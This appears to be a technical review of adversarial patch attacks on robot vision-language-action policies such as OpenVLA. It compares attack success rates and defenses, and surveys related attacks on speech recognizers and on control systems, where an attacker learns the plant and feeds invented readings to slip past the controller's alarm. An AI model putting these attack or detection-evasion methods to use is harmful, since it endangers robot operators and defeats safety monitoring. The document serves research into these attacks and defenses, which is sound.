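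$$\mathcal{L}_{traj} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \cos\left(\hat{D}^{(t)}, d_{u^*}\right)$$

$\hat{D}^{(t)}$ is the direction in which the model would move the gripper, given frame $t$ with the patch pasted in. This direction has to be computed from OpenVLA's bin probabilities, as in UADA, for a gradient to reach the pixels. The paper doesn't state this step explicitly.

The target $d_{u^*}$ is the same for every frame. In the example, the loss rewards a patch that makes the model propose a leftward movement on all $K$ frames, whether the gripper has just set off or is close to the bowl. So although the team chooses the direction based on its curvature, training produces a patch that adds a steady bias. If the patch worked perfectly, the path would bend once, where the patch appears, and then run straight to the left with no curvature.

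The robots in the simulator behaved less tidily, and the team describes oscillations, overshoots and detours. These probably come from the policy steering back towards its task while the patch keeps diverting the arm. At the first patched step on Long, the proposed movement mostly differed from the clean one by 30 to 60 degrees. If the targets were usually close to a full reversal, as in the example, the patch turned the arm only part of the way.

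### Failure rates in simulation

The team ran each of the 40 LIBERO tasks 100 times, using the version of OpenVLA trained on that suite. For comparison, it also computed patches with UADA, UPA and TMA from the same $K$ frames. Averaged over the four suites, the robot failed this often:

| Attack | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ | $K = 30$ | $K = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix patch | 58.7% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
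| UADA | 23.6% | 42.4% | 58.9% | 56.5% |
| UPA | 34.1% | 42.8% | 55.9% | 55.1% |
| TMA | 33.1% | 42.8% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

The prefix patch caused the highest failure rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of suite and $K$. The exception was Spatial at $K = 10$, where UPA reached 35.2 percent and the prefix patch 33.4 percent. With 20 frames, the prefix patch's rate on Spatial more than doubled to 70.4 percent. On Object, its rate was 83.2 percent with only 10 frames.

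The older attacks were at a disadvantage in this comparison because all four methods got only 50 adjustments of the pixels. In their original form, UADA, UPA and TMA make 50 adjustments for each of many batches of images. In *ExecGap*, Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave UADA and TMA a hundred complete recordings per suite, and OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero in every case but one, where it was 1.2 percent. So the comparison can't show whether the 55 to 59 percent at $K = 30$ is low because the attacks saw few frames, because they had few adjustments, or both.

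Both losses contribute. At $K = 30$ the average ASR fell from 81.0 to 64.2 percent without the semantic loss and to 67.0 percent without the trajectory loss. At $K = 10$ it fell from 58.7 to about 47 percent in both cases. In a few settings, removing a loss raised the ASR slightly. On Goal at $K = 10$, for example, the ASR was 49.2 percent without the semantic loss and 47.0 percent with it.

The average ASR at $K = 30$ dropped from about 80 percent to 44.6 percent when the team used 50 candidate directions instead of 100, which is hard to explain. The best of 50 random directions is typically within about 14 degrees of straight back, compared with 10 degrees for the best of 100, and such a small change in the target shouldn't nearly halve the attack's effect. The 44.6 percent is also far below the 67.0 percent that the team got with no trajectory loss. The two experiments may have differed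 in some other way, but the paper doesn't mention one.

### Counting delays

A robot that takes twice as long to put the bowl on the plate still counts as a success under the ASR. The team therefore adds a normalized attack success rate (nASR), which gives partial credit for delay. A failed run scores 1. A run that succeeds scores:

$$\text{nASR} = \frac{\max(0,\; T_{attack} - T_{benign})}{T_{max} + 1 - T_{benign}}$$

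$T_{benign}$ is the number of steps the clean run took, $T_{attack}$ is the number under attack, and $T_{max}$ is the step limit. If the limit is 520, the clean run took 270 steps and the attacked run took 395, the delay of 125 steps is divided by 251 to give a score of about 0.5. An attacked run that finishes on the last permitted step scores just under 1.

At $K = 30$, the prefix patch had an average nASR of 89.3 percent, compared with 76 to 80 percent for the older attacks. The gap is narrower than for the ASR because the older attacks also slowed the robot a lot. On Long at $K = 10$, UADA had an ASR of 12.0 percent and an nASR of 73.3 percent, so the robots that still succeeded used about 70 percent of their spare steps on average.

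The nASR needs a baseline, which the paper doesn't provide. A run that finishes early scores zero, the same as a run with no delay, so random variation in running time raises the average. Measuring the nASR with a patch of random noise would show how much of the 89.3 percent is due to the attack.

### Runs that fail without any attack

The ASR also counts runs that would have failed anyway, which is a common convention. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), for instance, treats the plain failure rate as the attack success rate. But the convention makes the 12.0 percent for UADA on Long very strange.

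Without an attack, OpenVLA's failure rate on Long was 46.3 percent in the tests by Taowen Wang and colleagues. Other studies measured 45.8 percent (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, in *Beyond Patch Removal*), 50.6 percent (*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*) and 59.2 percent (Tang and colleagues). Taken at face value, the 12.0 percent would mean that a patch designed to ruin the robot's movements prevented about three quarters of the failures. Six of the twelve figures for the older attacks on Long are below 46 percent, as is the prefix patch's 37.2 percent at $K = 10$ without the semantic loss, so the 12.0 percent is not an isolated case.

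The most likely explanation is that the team left out runs that fail without an attack. The nASR formula requires the number of steps the clean run took to finish, and a failed run has no such number. If the team kept only runs whose clean version succeeded, an ASR of 12.0 percent on Long is quite possible. However, the paper describes the ASR as covering all episodes, mentions no exclusions and gives no clean failure rates for its own models. Alternatively, the team's setup may have had a much lower clean failure rate than everyone else's.

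The prefix patch at $K = 30$ is a strong attack whether or not the team excluded runs that fail without a patch. If it excluded them, the patch ruined 81 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. If it counted all runs, and the clean failure rate was the usual 23.5 percent, then 57.5 of the 81 points are due to the patch, or about 75 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. The same correction lowers UADA from 59 to 46 percent, so the prefix patch's lead grows from 22 points to about 29.

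### What would a plain grey square do?

A patch can make a robot fail because its pattern misleads the model or because it hides something the robot needs to see. The standard way to tell these apart is to put a patch of noise or plain grey in the same place. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, which would be especially useful here because their method targets the part of the image with the most attention.

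Other studies have tried meaningless patches on OpenVLA elsewhere in the image. The table below shows the failure rates. The figures for no patch and for background noise come from Taowen Wang and colleagues, and those for random spots come from *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, which used them as baselines for its own attack.

| Suite | No patch | Noise in the background | Noise at random spots | Grey at random spots | Prefix patch, $K = 10$ | Prefix patch, $K = 30$ |
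|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 28.8% | 33.8% | 38.0% | 33.4% | 73.8% |
| Object | 11.6% | 14.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 83.2% | 90.7% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 72.8% |
| Long | 46.3% | 48.4% | 78.5% | 76.4% | 71.0% | 86.6% |
| Average | 23.5% | 28.3% | 51.0% | 51.9% | 58.7% | 81.0% |

The random-spot patches were somewhat larger than the prefix patch, and OpenVLA failed 31.3 percent of its clean runs in that study, so the comparison is rough. Still, a grey square at a random spot added about 20 points to the failure rate. Wu and colleagues also saw a large drop in success on Long with a random patch. Meaningless patches have little effect in the background, however. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put grey squares and scrambled versions of a UADA patch on background areas, and OpenVLA's success rate stayed within a point of its usual 68.8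 percent. Patches at random spots probably do more harm because they sometimes cover an object or the gripper.

At $K = 10$, the prefix patch does no better than a randomly placed grey square on the Spatial suite, and does worse on Long. At $K = 30$, it does better than the square on every suite. But a grey square on the most-attended spot would probably do more harm than a randomly placed one, and nobody has measured how much more.

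The ablations help limit how much of the attack's success could come from the patch simply covering its spot in the image. They change only the patch's pixels, not its position, and removing the semantic loss lowered the average ASR at $K = 30$ from 81.0 to 64.2 percent. If an incomplete attack pattern does at least as much harm as plain grey, covering the spot accounts for at most 64 of the 81 percentage points, and the pattern for at least 17. The surprising ASR of 44.6 percent with 50 candidate directions, if correct, would raise the pattern's share to at least 36 points.

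On the ten Goal tasks, patches at the most-attended spot caused more failures than patches at random spots. The team takes this to confirm that the important regions are the best places to mislead the model. Those regions are also the best places to block its view, so the result fits both explanations.

The paper treats the attacker who sees the whole run as a theoretical upper bound. It reports how long a UADA-style patch takes to compute from a whole run, but gives no failure rate for that patch or for its own method with all the frames. So we can't tell how much seeing only 30 frames weakens the attack. Other studies reach a 100 percent failure rate with complete recordings, but they aren't a fair comparison because they use different loss functions, larger patches and far more adjustments.

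### A stronger model

Hume draws several candidate actions and selects one using a learned estimate of their value. *Hume* (2025) reports that the model succeeds in 98.6 percent of LIBERO runs without an attack, so almost every failure under attack must be due to the patch.

The prefix patch made Hume fail 60.1 percent of the time at $K = 10$ and 84.2 percent at $K = 30$, slightly more often than OpenVLA. Removing either of the losses lowered the failure rate at $K = 30$ to about 74 percent. These are probably the most convincing simulation results, though the team did not test the older attacks or a noise patch on Hume.

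They also look surprisingly high compared with Tang and colleagues' results for two other strong models. With UADA patches based on a hundred complete recordings per suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 66.6 percent of the time on average and π0 62.3 percent, compared with about 91 and 87 percent with a random patch. A patch computed from 30 frames of a single run thus seems to have done far more harm than one computed from a hundred full recordings.

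This may be because Hume is easier to attack than the other two models, or because a patch made for one run works better than one shared by a whole suite. Another possible reason is that Tang and colleagues kept their patches off the objects. Running the prefix attack on OpenVLA-OFT, with a grey square for comparison, would help settle the question.

### Compression, blur and stronger defenses

Adversarial patterns sometimes depend on fine detail that image processing destroys, so the team tested two simple defenses at $K = 30$, processing each image before the model received it. The average ASR was 81.0 percent without a defense, 79.2 percent with JPEG compression, and 80.2 percent with Gaussian blur.

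Evidently, either the pattern doesn't rely on very fine detail or part of the effect comes from the patch covering objects, since a blurred patch hides a bowl as well as a sharp one does. The paper doesn't report how often OpenVLA fails on compressed or blurred images without a patch. If compression or blurring itself causes some failures, these would cancel out part of any benefit.

JPEG and blur are weak defenses by current standards. RECLAIM, by Zhu and colleagues, looks for image areas that keep attracting the model's attention for reasons other than the robot's own arm. It tries several edits on each area, such as greying it or filling it in from its surroundings, and keeps an edit if it reduces the model's attention to that area and makes the model more certain about its next action. Under UADA patches, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0 to 52.9 percent, compared with 40.8 percent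 for an older method that uses a separate image-segmentation model. RECLAIM roughly doubles the time per step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds, and on clean runs it lowered success on Long from 50 to 30 percent, though with only 20 runs.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims to guarantee a limit on how much a patch can change a robot's action. Its defense uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one fully covers any patch up to a chosen size. It computes an action with one mask in place and accepts the action only if adding any second mask barely changes it. One of those second masks must hide the patch, so an accepted action is always close to one that the patch could not have influenced. In simulation, four models with the defense succeeded in 84 to 94 percent of runs under patch attacks. On a physical arm, a patch cut the success rate of π0.5 from 90 to 40 percent, and the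 defense raised it to 60, in ten trials. The checks take a lot of computation, with at least 66 runs of the model per decision when there are 64 masks.

Neither study tested a prefix patch. Both defenses remove the patch from the image, but this doesn't restore a bowl that the patch covered. If the prefix attack works largely by covering objects, these defenses should work less well against it than against patches in the background.

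### The printed patch

For the physical trials, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues used OpenVLA, an overhead camera and a ROKAE arm with a two-finger gripper. They printed the patch at 18 by 18 centimetres and mounted it on a rigid stand in the workspace, facing the camera. The robot attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
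|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move the toy tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 58% | 8% |

These drops, from 36 successes to 6 and from 29 to 4, are far too large to be chance. The patch made roughly 85 percent of the runs that would have succeeded fail. The team reports success with and without the patch, so we can account for runs that fail even without it.

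A blank board of the same size would have been a useful control. An 18-centimetre square is large for a tabletop, and OpenVLA's training data has no such board there. Depending on where it stands, the board could hide part of the scene or cast a shadow. The paper doesn't give the value of $K$ for these trials, and it doesn't say whether the team computed a new patch for each run or how it brought the board in after step $K$. If the board was in place from the start, the trials tested a printed patch in general rather than the prefix setting.

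Tang and colleagues offer a partial comparison. Two of them, Tianyu Hao and Keke Tang, also worked on the prefix attack, and both studies used the same model of arm with OpenVLA. Their patch steers the robot towards movements that the arm's joints and motors carry out poorly. They computed it from complete recordings and placed the print flat on the table, where it hid nothing. The success rate fell from 74 to 36 percent, with 50 trials in each condition. This 38-point drop was smaller than the prefix attack's drops of 50 and 60 points, even though the attacker had more information. The tasks and the attacks' aims differ, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that the size and position of the printed patch matter a great deal.

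### Who has taken up the setting

As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have published a test of the prefix attack. Wu and colleagues cite the paper, but their experiments use a different patch, which they compute in advance from other runs.

Newer attacks still mostly use large collections of frames. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) fits a single patch, disguised as an ordinary picture, to a wide variety of observations so that it works across scenes and tasks. Tang and colleagues also cite the prefix paper, but they give their attacker ten complete expert recordings per task. Six months have passed, two members of the original team have gone back to using whole recordings, and the 81 percent figure is still supported by only one set of experiments.

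## Watching longer against acting sooner

An attacker on the bowl task who waits for 40 frames instead of 10 can base the patch on four times as much of the run, but the robot gets 30 more undisturbed steps to do its job. Any attacker who has to learn from the run they are attacking faces this tradeoff. Researchers in speech recognition and control theory studied it before anyone tried it on robot arms, and for one simple kind of machine they worked out how much an attacker gains from each further step of watching.

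### Noise for words nobody has spoken yet

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem for voice commands. A phone near a smart speaker listens to someone giving a command and plays noise that makes the smart speaker mishear it. The noise mixes with the voice in the air, so it can only disturb sounds that are still to come. As the command goes on, the attacker has heard more of it but has less left to disturb.

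If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the sound samples and $r_t$ is the noise added to sample $t$, the restriction is:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } d+1 < t \le n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the number of samples that pass while the attacker computes and plays the noise. With $d = 0$, this is the streaming attacker defined earlier.

The recognizer in the experiment could identify ten words, such as "yes" and "stop", from one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and had to decide when to play them. For comparison, the team used a slow search procedure that had access to the whole recording and looked for the five most damaging moments. The team then trained a neural network to predict those moments from only the part of the recording that had already played. Using this network in real time,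 the attacker changed the recognizer's answer in up to 43.5 percent of recordings, compared with 90.5 percent for the search procedure.

In one recording, the network's predictions settled only after half of the speech had passed, and by then the network had already played three of its five bursts. Silence at the start of a recording didn't help the network, because its predictions hardly changed until the person spoke.

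Most of the 47-point gap probably arose because the network was not very good at copying the search procedure, rather than because it lacked the rest of the recording. The live attacker's bursts differed from the search procedure's choices by 0.1135 seconds on average, and the same network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds when it was given the full recording. The search procedure's own answers also varied from one attempt to the next.

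*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) gives a better idea of the tradeoff. It aims to protect conversations from eavesdropping software, so it targets a system that transcribes whole sentences. Its network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of quiet noise for the speech that comes next. The network looks for a sound that would disrupt whatever is likely to follow, rather than trying to guess the exact words.

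| Noise played over the speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise of the same loudness | 12.8% |
| Gradient attack on the sound just heard, played over the next sound | 20.5% |
| Noise forecast from the last two seconds | 80.2% |
| Gradient attack with the whole recording | 100.9% |

Forecasting did about three quarters as much damage as using the whole recording. An attack on the sound just heard had almost no effect a moment later. When the team played the noise made for one recording over another, the error rate dropped from 80.2 to 35.0 percent, so most of the effect depended on having listened to that speaker. The error rate can exceed 100 percent because it counts words that the software inserts.

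The team also tested noise that starts late. A late start leaves less speech to attack, so they calculated how far the error rate would fall for that reason alone. The actual drop was larger, and they attribute the difference to the future being harder to predict further ahead. However, the network in this test had learned to attack with no delay, so the change in timing alone would also weaken its attack.

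### Learning a machine before taking it over

Control engineers call the machine or process they are controlling a plant. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who has broken into the network between a plant and its controller. The attacker can read and replace everything that passes between them, but doesn't know how the plant behaves. In the simplest case the plant follows this equation:

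$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k$$

$X_k$ is the plant's state at step $k$, which the sensor reports, $U_k$ is the controller's command, and $W_k$ is a random disturbance. The number $a$ is how much of the current state carries over to the next step. The controller knows $a$ from long experience, and the attacker has to find it out:

1. For $L$ steps, the attacker only watches, and estimates $a$ from how each reading follows from the one before. Call the estimate $\hat{a}$.
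2. From step $L+1$, the attacker sends the plant commands meant to wreck it.
3. At the same time, the attacker sends the controller invented readings $V_k$, computed as $V_{k+1} = \hat{a}V_k + U_k$ plus fresh random noise, so that the plant appears to be working normally.

The controller has an alarm. At each step it subtracts what it expected, $a$ times the last reading plus the command, from the new reading. In normal operation only the random disturbance remains. The controller averages the squares of these remainders over a long test and shuts the plant down if the average is more than $\delta$ away from its usual value. (In this section $\delta$ is the alarm's tolerance and not a perturbation.)

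With invented readings, the remainder is the attacker's noise plus $(\hat{a} - a)V_k$. If $1/\beta$ is the average square of the invented readings, the error in the estimate raises the controller's average by $(\hat{a} - a)^2/\beta$. The attacker therefore escapes detection if $(\hat{a} - a)^2$ is less than $\delta\beta$. A looser alarm or smaller invented readings make this easier.

What remains is the chance that $L$ steps of watching give such a good estimate. The attacker uses least squares, which picks the $\hat{a}$ that best fits the readings. According to a known result, the chance that this estimate is off by $\eta$ or more is at most $2/(1+\eta^2)^{L/2}$. Setting $\eta^2 = \delta\beta$ and subtracting from one gives the lower bound:

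$$P(\text{undetected}) \ge 1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta\beta)^{L/2}}$$

In one of the team's examples, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.1$, so $\delta\beta = 0.11$. The bound is about 0.30 after 20 steps of watching, 0.75 after 40 and 0.91 after 60. Watching for 40 steps instead of 20 raises the bound by 0.45, but another 20 steps add only 0.16.

The bound is conservative. At 13 steps or fewer it is below zero and so gives no information, yet in the team's simulations an attacker who had watched for only eight steps did fairly well. That attacker escaped detection more often than one using a replay attack, which recorded 20 steps of normal readings and played them to the controller in a loop.

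Replay is probably weak here because it repeats the same readings. In this simulation each command depended only on the latest reading, so old readings produced the old commands again, and the alarm kept averaging the same 20 disturbances. The average square of 20 random values is within 10 percent of its expected value only about a quarter of the time, and repeating the values doesn't bring it any closer. An attacker with an estimate of $a$ can keep adding new noise instead. For a plant with two linked quantities, 40 steps of learning also did better than replaying a 50-step recording.

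In all of this, the attacker loses only time by waiting, because the plant runs with no set end. A follow-up by Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), also called *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, quantifies what the attacker loses by acting sooner. To stay hidden for twice as long, the attacker has to watch for about twice as long beforehand.

An attacker can also ease this trade-off by learning while acting. Rangi and colleagues let the attacker keep improving its estimate after the takeover. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in November 2026, distinguishes eavesdroppers from active attackers, who inject their own signals to learn faster but risk being detected when the plant behaves oddly. The attacker in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) starts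 with no knowledge of the plant and learns through repeated rounds of interference, hiding the effects each time.

An attacker who has to commit to one patch can do none of this. The plant attacker's invented readings include the controller's latest command at every step, so the attack responds to events throughout the takeover, while a patch's pixels are fixed. The plant attacker also controls the plant directly and hides the damage from an alarm. A patch attacker can influence the arm only through the camera, using a patch that is in plain view.

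The two attackers also need to learn different things. The prefix attacker of Xiaofei Wang and colleagues can already compute gradients through the robot's policy and needs the opening frames mainly to learn the scene's layout and how the arm moves. The plant attacker does not initially know the one number its attack depends on.

### Making the plant harder to learn

The usual defence against replay is a watermark, a secret random signal that the controller adds to its commands and then looks for in the readings. This fails against an attacker who can read the commands, because the invented readings will contain the watermark too. Khojasteh and colleagues propose adding a "privacy-enhancing signal" to spoil the attacker's estimate during the watching phase.

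In one simulation the signal was random noise with a variance of 9 or 16, compared with 1 for the natural disturbances. The attacker's success fell, and it fell further with the stronger noise. The team says the noise made $a$ harder to estimate, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for this example. An attacker who sees the full command can subtract the noise, and the larger swings it causes in the plant make $a$ easier to estimate. The noise also enlarges the invented readings, which magnifies any remaining error in $\hat{a}$. Over a long test these two effects should roughly cancel, so the drop is hard to explain unless the simulated attacker couldn't see the added noise.

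The team warns that strong noise can speed up the attacker's learning. The signal for which they prove a benefit instead pushes the plant closer to rest, because a plant that hardly moves reveals little about $a$. This lowers an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success that holds for any learning method. However, the signal made control worse in a simulation that scored the controller on the combined size of its readings and commands.

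Rangi and colleagues calculate the minimum energy that a controller has to put into its commands to catch the attacker quickly. Under their assumptions, this minimum doubles if the time to detection is halved, and quadruples if the attacker's estimate becomes twice as accurate. Since the controller has no information about when somebody started watching, it has to use this energy all the time.

A defender can also mislead the attacker. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the defender briefly changes how the system behaves while the attacker is gathering data, so the attacker works out the wrong attack. This works only if the defender suspects someone is watching.

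These defences would do little against the prefix patch, because the attacker already has the policy. A robot could perhaps vary its first movements or start with its camera pointing elsewhere, so that the attacker learns less about the rest of the run from the opening frames. But this would slow the robot down, and it wouldn't hide a table that the attacker can see anyway.

### Spending a few attacks well

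Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attacker who intercepts data on its way from a car's sensors to its control system. Each change could expose the attacker, so the attacker may change only $k$ of the $n$ items. The attacker also can't change an item once it has passed.

This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order and has to accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject about the first 37 percent and then accept the first candidate who is better than all of them. When $n$ is large, this gets the best candidate about 37 percent of the time.

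The team's method, VIRTUAL+, does much the same with $k$ choices. It watches the first part of the stream without attacking and lists the $k$ items that would have been easiest to attack. It then attacks any item that is easier than the hardest one on the list, updating the list as it goes, until it has made $k$ attacks. The team proves that with two, three and four choices, the method will get on average at least 42.7, 45.7 and 47.7 percent of what an attacker who saw everything in advance would get, provided the stream is long. With two choices, it is best to stop watching and start attacking after about 38 percent of the stream.

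In experiments on image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, the method did much better than these guarantees. The attacker could choose ten images from a shuffled stream and had to judge them with a different model from the one under attack.

| Images | Ten at random | VIRTUAL+ | Best ten, seen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.1% | 68.2% | 80.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 31.9% | 91.5% | 100% |

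Each figure is the share of the ten attacks that succeeded. Choosing the right moments mattered a lot, and the attacker did nearly as well without seeing the whole stream first.

But the stream was in random order, so its first third was a fair sample of the rest. In a robot's run, the arm always approaches the bowl, grasps it, carries it and puts it down in that order, so an attacker who watches the first third may see no grasp and not learn what an easy target looks like. The photographs also don't depend on earlier attacks, as a robot's frames do.

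### A worked illustration

A robot's run does have an end, so waiting uses up steps that the attacker could have disturbed. To see how the two sides of the trade might balance, multiply the bound for the plant by the share of the run that is left after $L$ steps:

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{1.11^{L/2}}\right) \times \frac{T - L}{T}$$

This is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that damage is proportional to the time remaining, and the bound comes from a plant that never stops. With $\delta\beta = 0.11$ as before, the product is largest at these values:

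| Length of run, $T$ | Best $L$ | Share of the run watched | Product at the best $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.45 |
| 220 | 57 | 26% | 0.67 |
| 520 | 74 | 14% | 0.82 |

When a run is five times as long, the attacker should watch for less than twice as long, because a decent estimate takes a certain number of readings however long the run is, and more readings after that add little. In the secretary problem, by contrast, the attacker watches the same share of a long stream as of a short one.

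The adversary has some leeway in when to stop watching. In a run of 220 steps, stopping at step 40 or step 80 lowers the product only from 0.67 to about 0.62, but stopping at step 20 lowers it to 0.27.

The best values of $L$ also depend heavily on using the bound instead of the true probability. If the controller cancels nearly all of each disturbance within one step, the error in $\hat{a}$ is roughly normal with variance $1/L$. The chance of staying hidden after 20 steps is then about 0.86, compared with 0.30 from the bound. With this estimate, the best $L$ falls to about 19, 29 and 42, roughly half the values from the bound.

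### The robot results, suite by suite

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested no prefix longer than 40 frames, so their results can only show whether going from 30 to 40 frames helped. The next table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, for the prefix patch and the three older attacks the team ran on the same frames.

| Suite | Step limit | Best $L$ in the illustration | Prefix patch | UADA | UPA | TMA |
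|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 57 | −1.4 | −11.3 | −5.8 | −6.5 |
| Object | 280 | 62 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Goal | 300 | 63 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Long | 520 | 74 | +2.5 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 |

All four attacks got worse on the two suites with the lowest step limits, and all four got better on Long. With 1,000 runs per suite, a change of one to three points could easily be chance, and every change for the prefix patch was that small. The older attacks' drops on Spatial are too big to be easily explained by chance. The pattern fits the idea that watching longer helps more in longer runs, but the evidence comes mostly from the baseline attacks.

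The team's explanation is that, on the shorter suites, a long prefix leaves little of the run to influence. Going by the step limits, this can't be the full explanation. On Spatial, the attacker still has 180 of the 220 steps left after watching 40 frames, compared with 190 after watching 30. Having 5 percent fewer steps left shouldn't reduce UADA's successes by a fifth.

Successful runs may end well before the limit, which would leave the attacker less time than it seems. The robot may also have done something important in those ten steps, such as closing the gripper on the bowl, before the attacker could prevent it. The paper doesn't report when the grasps happened or how long the clean runs took, and either detail would help decide between these explanations.

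Taken literally, the illustration predicts that all four suites would gain from more watching, since its best values are all well above 40. Three of them didn't gain under the prefix patch. The version with the sharper estimate comes closer, at 29 steps for Spatial and 42 for Long, but this is a coincidence, because there is no reason for one camera frame to be as informative as one reading from a plant.

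The plant and the robot differ in other ways too. Each reading from the plant contains a new random disturbance, which gives the attacker new information, while a robot's camera records several nearly identical frames every second. Ten more frames of an arm crossing an empty table may add little or nothing. The prefix attacker can also succeed with far fewer observations. Ten frames were enough for a failure rate of almost 59 percent, while the bound for the plant is still uninformative at ten readings. Some steps also matter far more than others to a robot's task, so the number of steps left is a poor measure of the harm an attacker can still do.

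### The time it takes to compute a patch

So far, the attacker's only delay has been the time spent watching, as if the patch were ready as soon as watching ended. On one Nvidia H100, a fast data-centre chip, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues needed 47 to 53 seconds to compute a patch from 30 frames, compared with 351 to 783 seconds for a patch computed from a whole run. A short prefix therefore saves computing time as well as watching time, but a physical robot keeps working while the patch is computed.

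At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions per second, a run on the Spatial suite ends within about 37 seconds, but the patch for that suite took 51 seconds to compute. On Object and Goal, the computation also took slightly longer than the longest possible run, so the run would have ended before the patch was ready. The attacker would have had time to use the patch only on Long, where the robot would have taken about 280 steps during the computation. That would have left roughly 210 of its 520 steps, and fewer if the attacker had to print the patch and carry it into the room.

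This is the delay $d$ in the formula of Gong and colleagues, and for a robot it can be far longer than the time spent watching. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) shortens such delays by doing most of the computation beforehand. The attack prepares a general perturbation on other images, then briefly adjusts it once the real image arrives. It fooled a classifier of handwritten digits every time at 1,250 images per second. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it succeeded about 60 percent of the time at 16 images per second.

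A prefix attacker could also prepare a patch on recordings of other runs, then use the opening frames only to adapt it to the table in front of the camera. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues don't report trying this. It might cut the computation to a few seconds, but the attacker would need a good set of recordings as well as the first frames of the run.

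## Why one unchanging perturbation can work on frames its maker never saw

A patch that is added at step 31 of a 220-step run has to work on up to 190 images that didn't exist when the attacker computed it. The arm moves and the bowl may leave the table, but the patch's pixels don't change. Patches computed from 30 opening frames still made OpenVLA fail 81 percent of the time, perhaps partly because the later images have a lot in common with the early ones.

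### Fitting one perturbation to many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that misleads a model on many different images. The technique comes from image classification, and Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, use it against surgical robots. They look for the perturbation with the best average score over a set of recorded observations:

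$$\delta^{\text{fixed}} = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(o, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $o$ is one observation, and the score $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ goes down as the damage goes up. When the goal is to make the robot fail, the score is minus the squared distance between the robot's actions with and without the perturbation. A perturbation that ruins one image and does nothing to 999 others gets a poor average, so the attacker has to find one that works on most images.

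The attacker adjusts the pixels along the average of the images' gradients. Gradients that point in the same direction add up, and gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, use a simple measure of how much survives:

$$R = \frac{\left\|\sum_i g_i\right\|}{\sum_i \|g_i\|}$$

The $g_i$ are the separate gradients. $R$ is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. Tae and Lee computed $R$ over the stages in which a policy works out a single action. If it were computed over the frames of a run instead, a high $R$ would mean that one patch can work on all of them.

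### What the frames have in common

A camera on a stand shows the same table from the same angle throughout a run. The light hardly changes, and the instruction stays the same at every step. A patch on the table keeps its place in the image, so its pixels always fall in the same squares of the model's grid.

The arm is also in nearly every picture. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that most robot training images come from a camera that watches the arm from outside. The patches they computed for three VLAs all contained shapes that looked like a robot arm. They suspect that the models' vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers, are overly tuned to how robot arms look. If so, a patch that resembles an arm could mislead the policy whatever else is in the frame. This is a hypothesis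 based only on how a few patches look.

Lu and colleagues, who design patches to work on many models, also saw gripper-like textures in patches made with the older UADA method. They treat the resemblance as a sign of overfitting, because those patches did less harm to other models. Both teams could be right, since a fake gripper may work on every frame for one model and fail on another.

The attack by Xu and colleagues, EDPA, never calculates an action. It needs only the encoders that turn the image and the instruction into embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each square of the image and each piece of text. The patch maximizes this average over images $v$:

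$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\right]$$

The first term grows as the squares' embeddings move away from their normal values, and the second grows as the similarity between the squares and the words of the instruction changes. Neither term depends on what the arm should do next, so a patch that scores well has a reasonable chance of working in every phase of the task. OpenVLA failed 100 percent of its runs with such a patch, 47 percent with a noise patch of the same size, and 25 percent with no patch.

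### What makes the frames differ

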